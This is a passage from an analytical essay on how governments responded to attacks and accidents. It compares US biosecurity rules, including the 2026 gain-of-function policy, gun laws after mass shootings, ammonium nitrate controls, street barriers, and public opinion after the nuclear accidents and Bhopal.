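A dispute that began in 2011 ended the delay. Scientists and officials disagreed about whether journals should publish two studies of modified H5N1 bird flu, one by a Dutch team. NIH had funded both without considering whether anybody might misuse the results. In March 2012 the government ordered its agencies to identify any projects in the unclassified biological research they conducted or funded that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and could have one of seven dangerous effects, similar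 to those the Fink committee had listed. The agencies then had to weigh each project's risks against its benefits and plan how to reduce the risks.

A second policy, in September 2014, required lead scientists at universities and other research institutions to flag such projects, and a review committee at each institution to assess them. The policy applied only to institutions that received federal money for life sciences, but it covered their projects even if somebody else paid for them. It exempted classified research, including the kind of biodefence work that the anthrax case might have given people reason to worry about.

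The H5N1 papers harmed nobody but changed policy within months. In Slovic's terms, they had high signal value because they suggested that scientists could use public money to make a dangerous virus worse without anyone first asking whether they should.

In the summer of 2014, the U.S. government disclosed three mistakes in its own laboratories. About 84 CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. CDC staff had sent out a fairly harmless flu virus contaminated with deadly H5N1. At an NIH laboratory, someone found vials of smallpox that had been in an unsecured storage area for more than fifty years. In October, the White House paused funding for new gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such studies alter a pathogen to make it more infectious or more harmful, or to let it infect new hosts.

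The pause covered gain-of-function research, although none of the accidents had involved it. Scientists were already arguing about that research, and work on viruses similar to the 1918 pandemic flu had caused an outcry earlier in the year. In July, 18 leading scientists called for a halt to experiments that might create pandemic pathogens, and nearly 300 others soon backed them. The accidents strengthened their argument, because a laboratory might make the same mistake with an enhanced virus. Without the earlier campaign, the government might only have tightened its handling procedures.

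The anthrax letters of 2001 and the laboratory accidents of 2014, which also involved anthrax, led to quite different policies. In 2001 people feared an enemy armed with a germ, so research looked like protection and the government paid for more of it. In 2014 the danger came from researchers, and the government stopped funding some of their work, which it had not done after the fatal letters, even when the FBI traced them to a researcher. The pause was narrow, though, and the White House later exempted seven studies from it.

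| Event | Harm | Main US response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 ill | Limits on possessing pathogens, and far more biodefence research | Weeks to months |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | None | Review of federally funded dual-use research | Months |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | No deaths | Pause on some gain-of-function funding | Months |
| COVID-19, from a disputed source | Millions dead | Order against dangerous gain-of-function research | More than five years |

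### COVID-19 and the rules of 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work and to write stricter rules. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), traces the order to a decades-old fear of accidental escapes from laboratories, which grew after the pandemic. Some people think the virus behind COVID-19 was genetically engineered, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Policymakers can evidently remain concerned about a risk for years even when nobody has established that the suspected accident happened. The long delay between the pandemic and the order suggests that the pandemic alone was not enough to prompt it. The order came a few months after a change of president, so politics probably determined much of the timing.

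On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued the policy that the order had called for. It bans federal funding for research likely to have any of seven effects if the consequences for society could be severe. Most of Fink's seven experiments are on the new list in some form, but turning a microbe into a weapon is not. The additions include bringing back an extinct pathogen and creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. So the government now refuses to fund experiments that Fink's committee wanted colleagues to review in 2003. The policy also covers all biological agents, whereas the policies of 2012 and 2014 covered only 15.

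Scientists who apply for federal money must now state in writing whether their work falls into a banned or borderline category. If it might, they and a review committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits, and a new national review body advises the funding agency. A scientist whose project unexpectedly falls into one of these categories must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves foreign countries or institutions that the government considers a threat.

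Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Huxiu reports that the suspension has halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, said that the new policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American microbiologists' society argued that the country should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

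NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the genetic engineering guidelines of the 1970s with rules for all biological hazards. Under the draft, NIH would require the institutions it funds to report infections caught in laboratories, releases that might endanger the public, and every incident in a high-containment laboratory.

The other measure deals with deliberate misuse. On 5 November the White House issued a policy meant to keep customers from buying the parts of a dangerous virus from companies that make DNA to order. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from suppliers that check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA "letters". The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Customers who spend private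 money can still use other suppliers, though bills pending in Congress would cover them.

The letters led to the rules on possession, the vetting of staff and much of the growth in biodefence research. The original list of pathogens and the Fink committee came before the letters, which also had little to do with the pauses and bans on particular experiments. No one can separate the letters' influence from that of the hijackings a few weeks earlier, after which Congress might have passed almost any measure against terrorism.

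Congress put the response to the letters into law, and the 2026 policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged. Presidents and agencies, by contrast, created most of the dual-use rules as conditions on federal money, and revised or replaced them in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026. A private laboratory that takes no federal money may therefore do many of the experiments the government now refuses to fund, but it must register to legally keep a flask of live anthrax like Ivins's.

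## Attacks that led to controls on the weapon or material

Few people outside a laboratory have any use for live anthrax, so Congress could restrict it without affecting many voters. Guns, fertiliser and trucks have millions of lawful users, and governments have responded to attacks with them in very different ways. Several countries outlawed whole classes of gun within weeks or months of a mass shooting. The United States has still not finished a rule on selling the fertiliser that the Oklahoma City bomber used in 1995. After terrorists drove trucks into crowds, cities put up barriers but did not restrict truck sales.

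### Gun laws after mass shootings

In March 1996 a man shot dead 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Six weeks later another man killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania, Australia. Britain and Australia both banned the kinds of gun the killers had used. New Zealand did the same in 2019, after a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

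| Attack | Victims killed | Time to a new rule | Main restriction | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, March 1996 | 17 | 11 months for most handguns, 20 months for the rest | Private handguns in Great Britain | Yes |
| Port Arthur, April 1996 | 35 | 12 days to a national agreement, then state laws | Most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Yes |
| Las Vegas, October 2017 | 60 | 14 months | "Bump stocks", a rifle accessory | No, struck down in 2024 |
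| Christchurch, March 2019 | 51 | 26 days | Most semi-automatic guns | Yes, through a change of government in 2023 |
| Bondi Beach, December 2025 | 15 | 37 days to a federal law | Imports (federal) and guns per owner (New South Wales) | In dispute |

The death toll does not explain which countries acted fastest or whose rules lasted. Britain was slower than Australia partly because its government waited for a judge's inquiry, and it then went further than the judge had recommended. Australia was quick partly because it had suffered several mass shootings since the 1980s and a national committee had already called for uniform gun laws in 1990. This history fits the view of DeLeo and colleagues that change tends to come after similar events accumulate. Legislation can also take years. In Norway, a far-right extremist shot dead 69 people in 2011, and parliament took until 2018 to pass a ban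 on many semi-automatic guns.

Guns were blamed after the attacks in Dunblane, Port Arthur and Christchurch, even though each gunman was dead or in custody within a day. This runs against what the experiments on fear and anger might suggest, that anger at a known culprit keeps people from blaming the weapon. One reason may be that the danger remained, because other people could still buy the same weapon. Another is that the killers at Dunblane and Christchurch held gun licences, so people could fairly ask why the state had allowed them such weapons. Hart and Honoré made an exception of this kind for people who give others the opportunity to do harm.

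Guns killed around 500 Australians a year in the mid-1990s, mostly by suicide, but those deaths had not led to national controls. The Port Arthur massacre did, though its victims were only about 7% of one year's total. The contrast resembles the one between the Tylenol murders and accidental overdoses, but it is weak evidence about the effect of intent, since suicide is deliberate too. Mass shootings also have no accidental equivalent, and a single event that kills dozens of strangers would probably get more attention than scattered deaths whatever its cause.

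### Australia after Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, told parliament that the government had to counter "both the motivation and the method", according to KSL's *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting*. Parliament passed a law for each on 20 January 2026, one on hate crimes and one on guns. The conservative Liberal Party supported the hate-crimes law, but it and its National allies opposed the gun law. Free Malaysia Today's *Australia’s lower house passes tougher gun laws following Bondi mass shooting* (2026) reports that the gun law passed the lower house by 96 votes to 45.

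The federal law created a national gun buyback scheme, tightened imports and let licensing officials use federal intelligence (Attorney-General's Department, 2026). The states control most other gun regulation. The federal government asked them all to pass reforms by 1 July 2026, according to a statement in PM Transcripts, an official archive. New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, had already acted within days of the attack. It limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters to ten. It also reclassified some weapons and cut licence terms from five years to two.

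By early November 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined the buyback. Together they have 29% of the country's 4.1 million guns, based on figures in the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026). Queensland, which has almost as many guns as New South Wales, refused. The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) reports that its premier objected to the cost and wanted to concentrate on laws against antisemitism, which address the motive rather than the weapon.

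Even in New South Wales the controls may not last. Nine months after the attack, the state's Liberal leader promised to freeze the buyback until an inquiry had finished, and to scrap the limits for farmers and competitive shooters who could show a need for more guns. The police minister called this a "stunning backflip", because the party had backed stronger laws just after Bondi (AAP, *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback*, 2026). Before the buyback opened on 2 November, owners had booked to surrender 2,430 guns. That is under 1% of the 274,000 that AAP's *Buyback bookings* (2026) gives as the most the state could collect, though it excludes any later bookings.

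In 1996 John Howard, a conservative prime minister, pushed the gun laws through with the support of the Labor opposition, so angry gun owners had no major party to turn to. Semi-automatics were also an obvious class of weapon to ban. Thirty years later most of them were already gone, and the Bondi gunmen used firearms that the father owned legally. He had six, and a limit of four would still have left him with enough guns for two people.

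JURIST's *Australia passes strict gun control and hate crime legislation* reported that the new rules would have barred both attackers, a father and son, from owning guns. The father would have been barred because the reforms restrict licences to Australian citizens and he was not one, and the son because the security service had once examined him. But these rules depend on who the buyer is, so a citizen with no record and the same plan could still own four guns.

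Australia has more guns now than before Port Arthur, as supporters of the new laws often point out. The 1996 controls mainly restricted types of gun, and the population has grown by about half since then, so the higher total does not mean that the controls have lapsed.

### The American ban on bump stocks

The man who killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017 had fitted his rifles with bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Bump stocks seemed easy to ban, since hardly anyone needs one for hunting or self-defence. Within days even the National Rifle Association, the most powerful American gun lobby, said that they should face more regulation.

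The association, however, wanted the federal firearms bureau to act rather than Congress. In December 2018 the bureau decided that a 1930s law against machine guns also covered bump stocks. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it did not. The case was about the wording of the old law, not the constitutional right to bear arms, so Congress could still ban bump stocks by passing a new law. It had not done so in the almost seven years between the shooting and the ruling.

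Regulators had reversed their earlier reading of the law to respond quickly, and the rule was valid only if the new reading was correct. Congress had also banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994, but it limited the ban to ten years and let it expire in 2004.

### Ammonium nitrate, in attacks and accidents

Farmers use ammonium nitrate as a fertiliser, and mining companies use it as an explosive. It has caused some of the worst industrial accidents on record and was used in the deadliest domestic bombing in American history, so, unlike guns, it allows a comparison between accidents and attacks.

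| Event | Deaths | Cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 1947 | About 580 | Fire on a ship | Rules on loading and handling in ports |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | Attack | Voluntary reporting, then a 2007 law on sales that never took effect |
| West, Texas, 2013 | At least 14 | Fire of disputed origin | A state storage law and federal rules on chemical accidents |
| Beirut, 2020 | More than 200 | Fire at a neglected store | A government's resignation, and checks on stockpiles abroad |

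Timothy McVeigh and his accomplice got the fertiliser for the Oklahoma City bomb by posing as farmers at a supply centre. Researchers then looked for a way to make the fertiliser non-explosive but could not find one, according to an industry spokeswoman quoted in MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011). The firearms bureau and the fertiliser industry instead asked dealers to report suspicious customers. The bombing helped prompt Congress to order a list of dangerous pathogens in 1996, but Congress did not order controls on sales of the fertiliser until December 2007.

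In August 2011, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed rules under which every buyer and seller of ammonium nitrate would have to register and the department would check their names against the terrorist watchlist. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a page from the DHS agency in charge, adds that buyers would have to show photo identification and businesses would have to keep records for two years. DHS published the proposal twelve days after the Norwegian extremist who shot 69 people had set off a fertiliser bomb in Oslo. The bombing did not speed up the rule, which DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still lists as a long-term action, with the next step dated "To Be Determined".

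Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015) reports that fertiliser makers wanted a national rule because states had begun to pass different ones, much as drug makers had preferred a single federal standard for tamper-evident packaging. The fertiliser makers were therefore not to blame for the delay. Mining companies, which already had to follow the firearms bureau's rules, wanted an exemption, and DHS said it was trying to limit the cost to business. By 2015 the market had changed so much that Bennie Thompson, the congressman who wrote the 2007 law, wanted the department to revise its proposal before finishing it, which meant further delay. Nothing forced a decision, either, because no later bombing in the United States came close to the one in Oklahoma City.

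It is also unclear how much the rule would have achieved. It would have made a purchase like McVeigh's riskier and easier to trace, but a watchlist identifies only people the authorities already suspect, so an attacker with a clean record could still have registered as a buyer.

DHS did complete a related programme. In 2007, using powers that Congress had granted in response to the September 11 attacks, it began to regulate security at plants and warehouses that held dangerous chemicals. According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, about 3,200 high-risk sites had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fencing and access. The programme also checked about 500,000 workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist, which cost the agency about $500,000 a year.

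The programme ended in July 2023 because its legal authority expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes how the extension then stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened business and duplicated other rules. Auditors had found some overlap with six other federal programmes, but the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2023) argued that Paul had no real objection to the extension and was using it to get a vote on an unrelated amendment.

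The CFATS chemical security programme lapsed, evidently without any public decision that the danger had passed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *230926 H R 4470 CFATS Reauthorization Senate* (2023), a letter from the country's main business lobby, urged senators to revive it, but more than three years later they have not. The number of federal staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 budget year to 52 in 2025, and the GAO reports that companies still consider the loss of the watchlist checks their biggest security problem.

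### How an arson finding weakened a safety rule

In April 2013, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, damaging nearby schools, homes and a nursing home, according to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014). The company had never told DHS about its stock, although the chemical security programme required it to. In 2015, Texas passed a law requiring dealers to keep the fertiliser away from anything that burns easily and letting fire marshals inspect their storage sites.

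The cause of the fire remains in dispute. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates industrial accidents, could not establish how it began, but blamed the explosion on poor storage and weak regulation. In May 2016 the firearms bureau announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately. It based this conclusion mainly on having ruled out the accidental causes it considered. No prosecution for the fire followed.

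The arson finding soon affected policy. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency issued stricter rules on preventing chemical accidents, which it had begun to write after the West explosion. The rules did not cover ammonium nitrate, which the agency had left off its list of regulated chemicals. Industry groups asked the incoming administration to reconsider them, partly because the explosion now appeared to be a crime. The agency delayed the rules and withdrew most of them in 2019, and a later administration restored many in 2024. The industry had other objections, and the change of president mattered at least as much as the arson finding. But the belief that someone had set the fire on purpose weakened the response by giving opponents a useful argument, even though badly stored fertiliser will explode whether a criminal or a faulty wire starts the fire.

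After the Beirut explosion of August 2020, people were angry at the officials who had left about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a port warehouse for almost six years despite repeated warnings. Lebanon's government resigned within a week, and politicians then obstructed the criminal investigation for years. Ports in several other countries checked their own stocks, but few people called for an end to the use of ammonium nitrate as a fertiliser.

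American officials responded to attacks with ammonium nitrate by trying to control who could buy it or get near it, and to accidents by regulating how people stored and moved it. The safety rules have lasted longer than the controls that followed attacks, at least for this chemical. Federal workplace standards for storing it date from 1971 and have no expiry date, whereas the sales rule never took effect and the site security programme lapsed after sixteen years.

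### The European Union's approach

The European Union's controls go further than those of the United States but demand less of most lawful buyers. Its current regulation on explosive precursors, ordinary chemicals that can be made into explosives, took effect in February 2021. Members of the public may not buy strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser or certain other precursors above set concentrations, although member countries can license individuals to buy some of those other chemicals. Farmers and businesses can still buy the restricted chemicals. Sellers must check that the purchase fits the buyer's trade and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

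The American proposal would have required the government to check every buyer. The European rule separates professional users from private ones and mostly leaves the judgement to the seller. This is easier to enforce where private buyers have little need for the product, since a gardener can use another fertiliser. But the Norwegian bomber would have looked like a professional user, because he had set up a farming business to buy fertiliser without arousing suspicion.

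EU regulations apply directly in every member country, so national parliaments did not have to pass the rule again and could not let it lapse on their own. By the time lawmakers tightened the regulation, Europe had also experienced more recent attacks with homemade explosives, including those in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. Those attacks and the EU's institutions may explain the difference between the two systems as much as the design of the rule does.

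### Trucks and barriers

On 14 July 2016 a man drove a rented truck through a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. Similar attacks followed in Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. In response, cities installed concrete blocks and steel posts and closed streets to traffic. Britain asked rental companies to join a voluntary security scheme, but none of the countries attacked restricted ordinary truck sales.

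Modern cities cannot run without trucks, and a truck has no feature that is useful only to a killer. Barriers protect people from any heavy vehicle, including one whose driver has a heart attack. Measures meant to prevent accidents can also limit attacks. In the Berlin attack of December 2016, the truck stopped sooner than it might have because it had automatic emergency braking, which the European Union had required on new trucks to reduce accidents.

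Once barriers become standard, people blame the authorities for any gaps. When a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 and killed 14 people, the city was replacing the faulty barriers on Bourbon Street. Survivors and relatives sued the city over the missing protection. Most of the argument was about posts and police cars, with very little about pickup trucks.

### When attacks lead to tool control

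British handguns were almost ideally suited to tool control. Their owners used them mainly for sport, could take up other kinds of shooting, and were too few to sway an election. Lawmakers could also define handguns without including farmers' shotguns. New Zealand's semi-automatics had more practical uses, especially in pest control, but most owners could manage with another type of gun, and parliament exempted some of those who could not. Only one member of parliament voted against the ban.

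Trucks meet almost none of these conditions. Ammonium nitrate meets some of them, because many farmers can use other fertilisers but mines consume enormous quantities of it. Attempts to make it inert failed, so regulators had no harmless version to require and had to control millions of tons of an ordinary product by regulating its buyers. When a tool has many lawful uses, governments tend to control access to the tool or to its likely targets, as they did with cockpit doors, sealed pill bottles and street barriers.

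An attacker who can't get a gun or make a bomb can still rent a van, so a ban on one weapon may save fewer lives than its supporters hope. This objection is weaker when the substitute is less deadly or harder to use. It also assumes that attackers plan carefully and aren't attached to a particular weapon, which is often untrue of mass shooters.

The strength of the lobby only partly explains whether controls succeeded. The ban on bump stocks failed even though they had few lawful uses, an ordinary rifle stock could replace them, and the gun lobby had accepted some regulation. The chemical security programme lapsed despite support from the businesses it regulated. In Australia, the same federal system that produced uniform laws in 1996 allowed most states to stay out of the buyback in 2026.

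These failures had more to do with how easily somebody could block or undo the control. New Zealand has a single chamber of parliament and no states, so a determined majority could pass a ban in under a month. In the United States, one senator could block an extension of the chemical programme that 409 representatives had supported. Governments are more likely to try to control a weapon or material when it has few uses, substitutes are available, opposition is weak and there is a clear feature to restrict. Whether the control survives depends more on its legal form. The British and New Zealand bans are acts of parliament with no expiry date, so their opponents need a majority to remove them, whereas opponents of the American chemical programme only had to wait for it to expire.

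Five gun cases and four ammonium nitrate disasters are too few to separate all these influences, and the famous shootings are famous partly because of the laws that followed. Even so, the cases are evidence against a simple link between the horror of an attack and the controls that follow. The attacks in Nice and Oklahoma City each had several times as many victims as the Dunblane shooting, but neither led to a lasting restriction on sales of the weapon or material used.

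## Accidents that left lasting concern: nuclear power and Bhopal

Italy closed its nuclear plants after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany decided to close its own after Fukushima. None of the attacks described so far led a country to give up a major industry in this way. Nobody intended the reactor accidents, including the earlier one at Three Mile Island, so they are the strongest evidence against the idea that people stay worried longer about deliberate harm.

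| Accident | Deaths | Opinion before and after | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Americans favoured new plants by 26 points before, 1 point just after and 12 points nine months later | Stricter safety rules, and no new US orders for about 30 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 31 soon afterwards, with up to 28,000 projected | 52% of West Germans supported nuclear power in 1982, 29% just after the accident | Italy's 1987 referendum and plant closures |
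| Fukushima, 2011 | None from acute radiation sickness, over 2,000 linked to the evacuation | 62% of Americans supported nuclear power in 2010, 57% in 2012 | Germany's exit, completed in 2023 |

### Three Mile Island and the American reactor orders

The core of one reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted on 28 March 1979. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks Harris polls that regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. Supporters' lead over opponents nearly vanished after the accident, recovered to 19 points by August, and disappeared again in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident. By January 1980 the lead was back to about half its earlier size.

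Opposition to nuclear plants had been growing before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978 Harris found that 56% of Americans were against having a nuclear plant in their community, and a CBS News/New York Times poll found almost no change just after the accident. Gallup recorded a rise in such opposition from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979, but the Harris figure suggests that most of this rise came before the accident. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only two points higher in the week after the accident than in October.

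Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, argue that the collapse of American reactor building, often blamed on the accident, had more to do with other factors. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, which left utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates reached about 20% soon after the accident. Builders had also started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Costs rose in France, West Germany and Britain too, without a comparable accident.

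Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The timing of the cancellations is partly consistent with this. Most came in 1979 or later, when new safety rules were adding costs and delays that may have led utilities to abandon doubtful projects. But an industry with no lasting orders since 1973 seems unlikely to have thrived even without the accident.

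### Chernobyl and Italy's referendum

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, give a projection of up to 28,000 extra cancer deaths worldwide over 50 years. They add that the true number could be as low as zero, because the projection assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, which may not hold.

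Hohenemser and Renn compared polls from 11 countries and found that after the Chernobyl accident, opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. Almost half the increase remained a year later. Opposition generally rose more where people had received more radiation, with a correlation of 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Greece was an exception. Opposition rose sharply there despite a moderate dose, perhaps because many Greeks had held no firm opinion before.

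Much of the fallout came down with rain, so which places received most of it depended on the weather. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, used this to compare Swedish municipalities. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, Mehic found that people in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party in 1988. A trend already under way is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion.

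After Chernobyl, Dutch voters turned against new nuclear plants and stayed opposed for about a decade, according to Good Authority's *Nuclear Accidents and Support for Nuclear Power*. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, found that Dutch people's estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were still rising at the end of 1987. By contrast, American worry about terrorism fell by more than twenty points within two months of its peak in October 2001.

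Italy's parliament adopted a plan to expand nuclear power in March 1986, a month before Chernobyl. About 65% of eligible Italians voted in a referendum in November 1987, and 80% of them chose to abolish laws that supported building new plants. Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks* describes how the Socialists and Communists, who had both favoured nuclear power, joined the campaign against it. The referendum was not about closing existing plants, but the government closed them anyway, and by 1990 it had decided to shut the last two. Activists had wanted a referendum since the late 1970s, but they lacked the votes to win until Chernobyl increased their support.

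Chernobyl's effect on reactor building elsewhere is less clear. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in the number of working reactors fell sharply after 1986, mostly in democracies. But reactors take years to build, so the number that open in a given year depends largely on much earlier decisions. The United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985 and issued no construction permits after 1979, so its fleet would have stopped growing at about that time even without the accident.

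### Fukushima and Germany's exit

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan and cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, though the Japanese government later accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Japanese officials link more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among old and sick people.

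Germany, about 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima, reacted to the accident more strongly than most countries. It shut eight of its 17 reactors within months, and parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the final closures until 15 April 2023. By then the fear that led to the law had faded, and polls found more Germans against the exit than for it.

Fukushima was only part of the reason Germany gave up nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in late 2010, then reversed itself a few months later, after the accident. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since Chernobyl. Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that 69% opposed the country's nuclear programme just after that accident, compared with 46% in 1982, and that opinion had recovered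 only partly a year later. Fukushima probably had such a large effect in Germany because Chernobyl had already left so much concern there.

Fukushima's effect on American support for nuclear energy is easy to overstate. Makarin and colleagues cite a fall in support from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016 as evidence that meltdowns change opinion. But The Washington Times (2023) gives Gallup's 2012 figure as 57%, so most of the fall came after that. Gallup attributed the 2016 low mostly to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary.

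### How the concern receded

American support for nuclear energy was back at 61% in March 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center found that about six in ten adults favoured more nuclear plants that year, up from 43% in 2020. Bisconti Research (2026) reported a record 77% in favour of nuclear energy and 23% against. Bisconti has long polled for the nuclear industry. Its two figures add up to 100%, so undecided people evidently had to choose a side.

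People remain warier of a nuclear plant near their home than of nuclear power in general. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that a record 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% still opposed a plant in their area. Local opposition was 45% in 1976 and 73% in June 1986. Most of the difference between 1976 and 2026 comes from people who had no opinion in 1976. Among those with an opinion, opposition was 52% in 1976, 76% in 1986, 65% in 2001 and 54% in 2026. The wording of the question also changed, but by these figures local opposition took about forty years to return to roughly its 1976 level.

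Support for nuclear power could recover without people feeling safe. In an Associated Press poll taken 20 years after Three Mile Island, 60% thought nuclear plants had become safer, yet support had fallen by ten points in a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* also reports that half of Americans expected a serious accident at a US plant, the same share as in 1989. The price of energy seems to have mattered more. Gallup has found that Americans generally favour nuclear power more when oil is expensive, and it links the latest rise in support partly to inflation.

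Governments and companies have changed course as well. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when it closed for economic reasons. In 2024 its owner announced a plan to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft. Italian voters rejected a nuclear revival in 2011, three months after Fukushima. But in September 2026, almost 39 years after Italy first rejected nuclear power, the Senate gave final approval to a bill that prepares for new plants. The vote was 81 to 51, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

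### Why people blamed the technology

Renn cites a national German study after Chernobyl in which only 15% thought the fallout would harm their own health, but more than 70% favoured banning nuclear energy or at least freezing its development. Officials had given confusing and contradictory advice, and radiation limits for milk differed between neighbouring countries and even between neighbouring German states. In Renn's view, people directed part of their anger about this at nuclear power, which seemed to have caused the trouble.

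On Hart and Honoré's account, people stop looking for causes when they reach a deliberate act such as an attack. The reactor accidents involved no attack, and people found only a series of mistakes, design flaws and management decisions. Some people did blame the organisations involved. Majorities of Americans accused the company that ran Three Mile Island of concealing the danger, and the Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell local residents about Chernobyl. But people had little reason to think that other operators were free of the same failings.

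Experts had also told the public that such accidents would not happen. Koomey and Hultman think Three Mile Island therefore did lasting damage to the industry's credibility, apart from any effect of the new safety rules. In early polls, between 50 and 75% of Americans refused to call the accident a freak occurrence. About 70% later thought an accident like Chernobyl could happen in the United States, although the Soviet reactor had a different and more dangerous design. Both accidents therefore had high signal value.

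Radiation is frightening in itself because people can't see it, it may cause cancer decades later, and few understand the doses involved. In Slovic's surveys, nuclear power ranked near the top for both dread and how poorly people thought they understood the risk. Fallout also has no clear end, unlike the propane accident in Burns and Slovic's simulation, which investigators could explain in ten days.

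Some of that dread may come from fear of deliberate harm. The sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed 26 years of American polls and found that opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, largely in step with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa concluded that Chernobyl had little effect on American opinion. If people associate reactors with bombs, part of their fear is about what an enemy might do, so nuclear power is an imperfect example of concern about accidents. But Rosa's evidence is only a correlation, and it can't explain why opposition in Sweden followed the pattern of rainfall.

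Nuclear power's competitors had reasons to keep attention on its safety. Makarin and colleagues studied votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress and found that donations from fossil-fuel companies were associated with more anti-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. They were no more likely than others to speak about other safety issues, so a general concern for public safety probably doesn't explain the change.

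### Union Carbide's claim of sabotage

People could blame the American company Union Carbide for the gas leak in Bhopal, India, but the company said an attacker had caused it. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant and reacted with methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. The gas spread over the city while people slept. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* gives estimates of 2,500 to 10,000 deaths, and counts that include people who died years later are higher. Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant.

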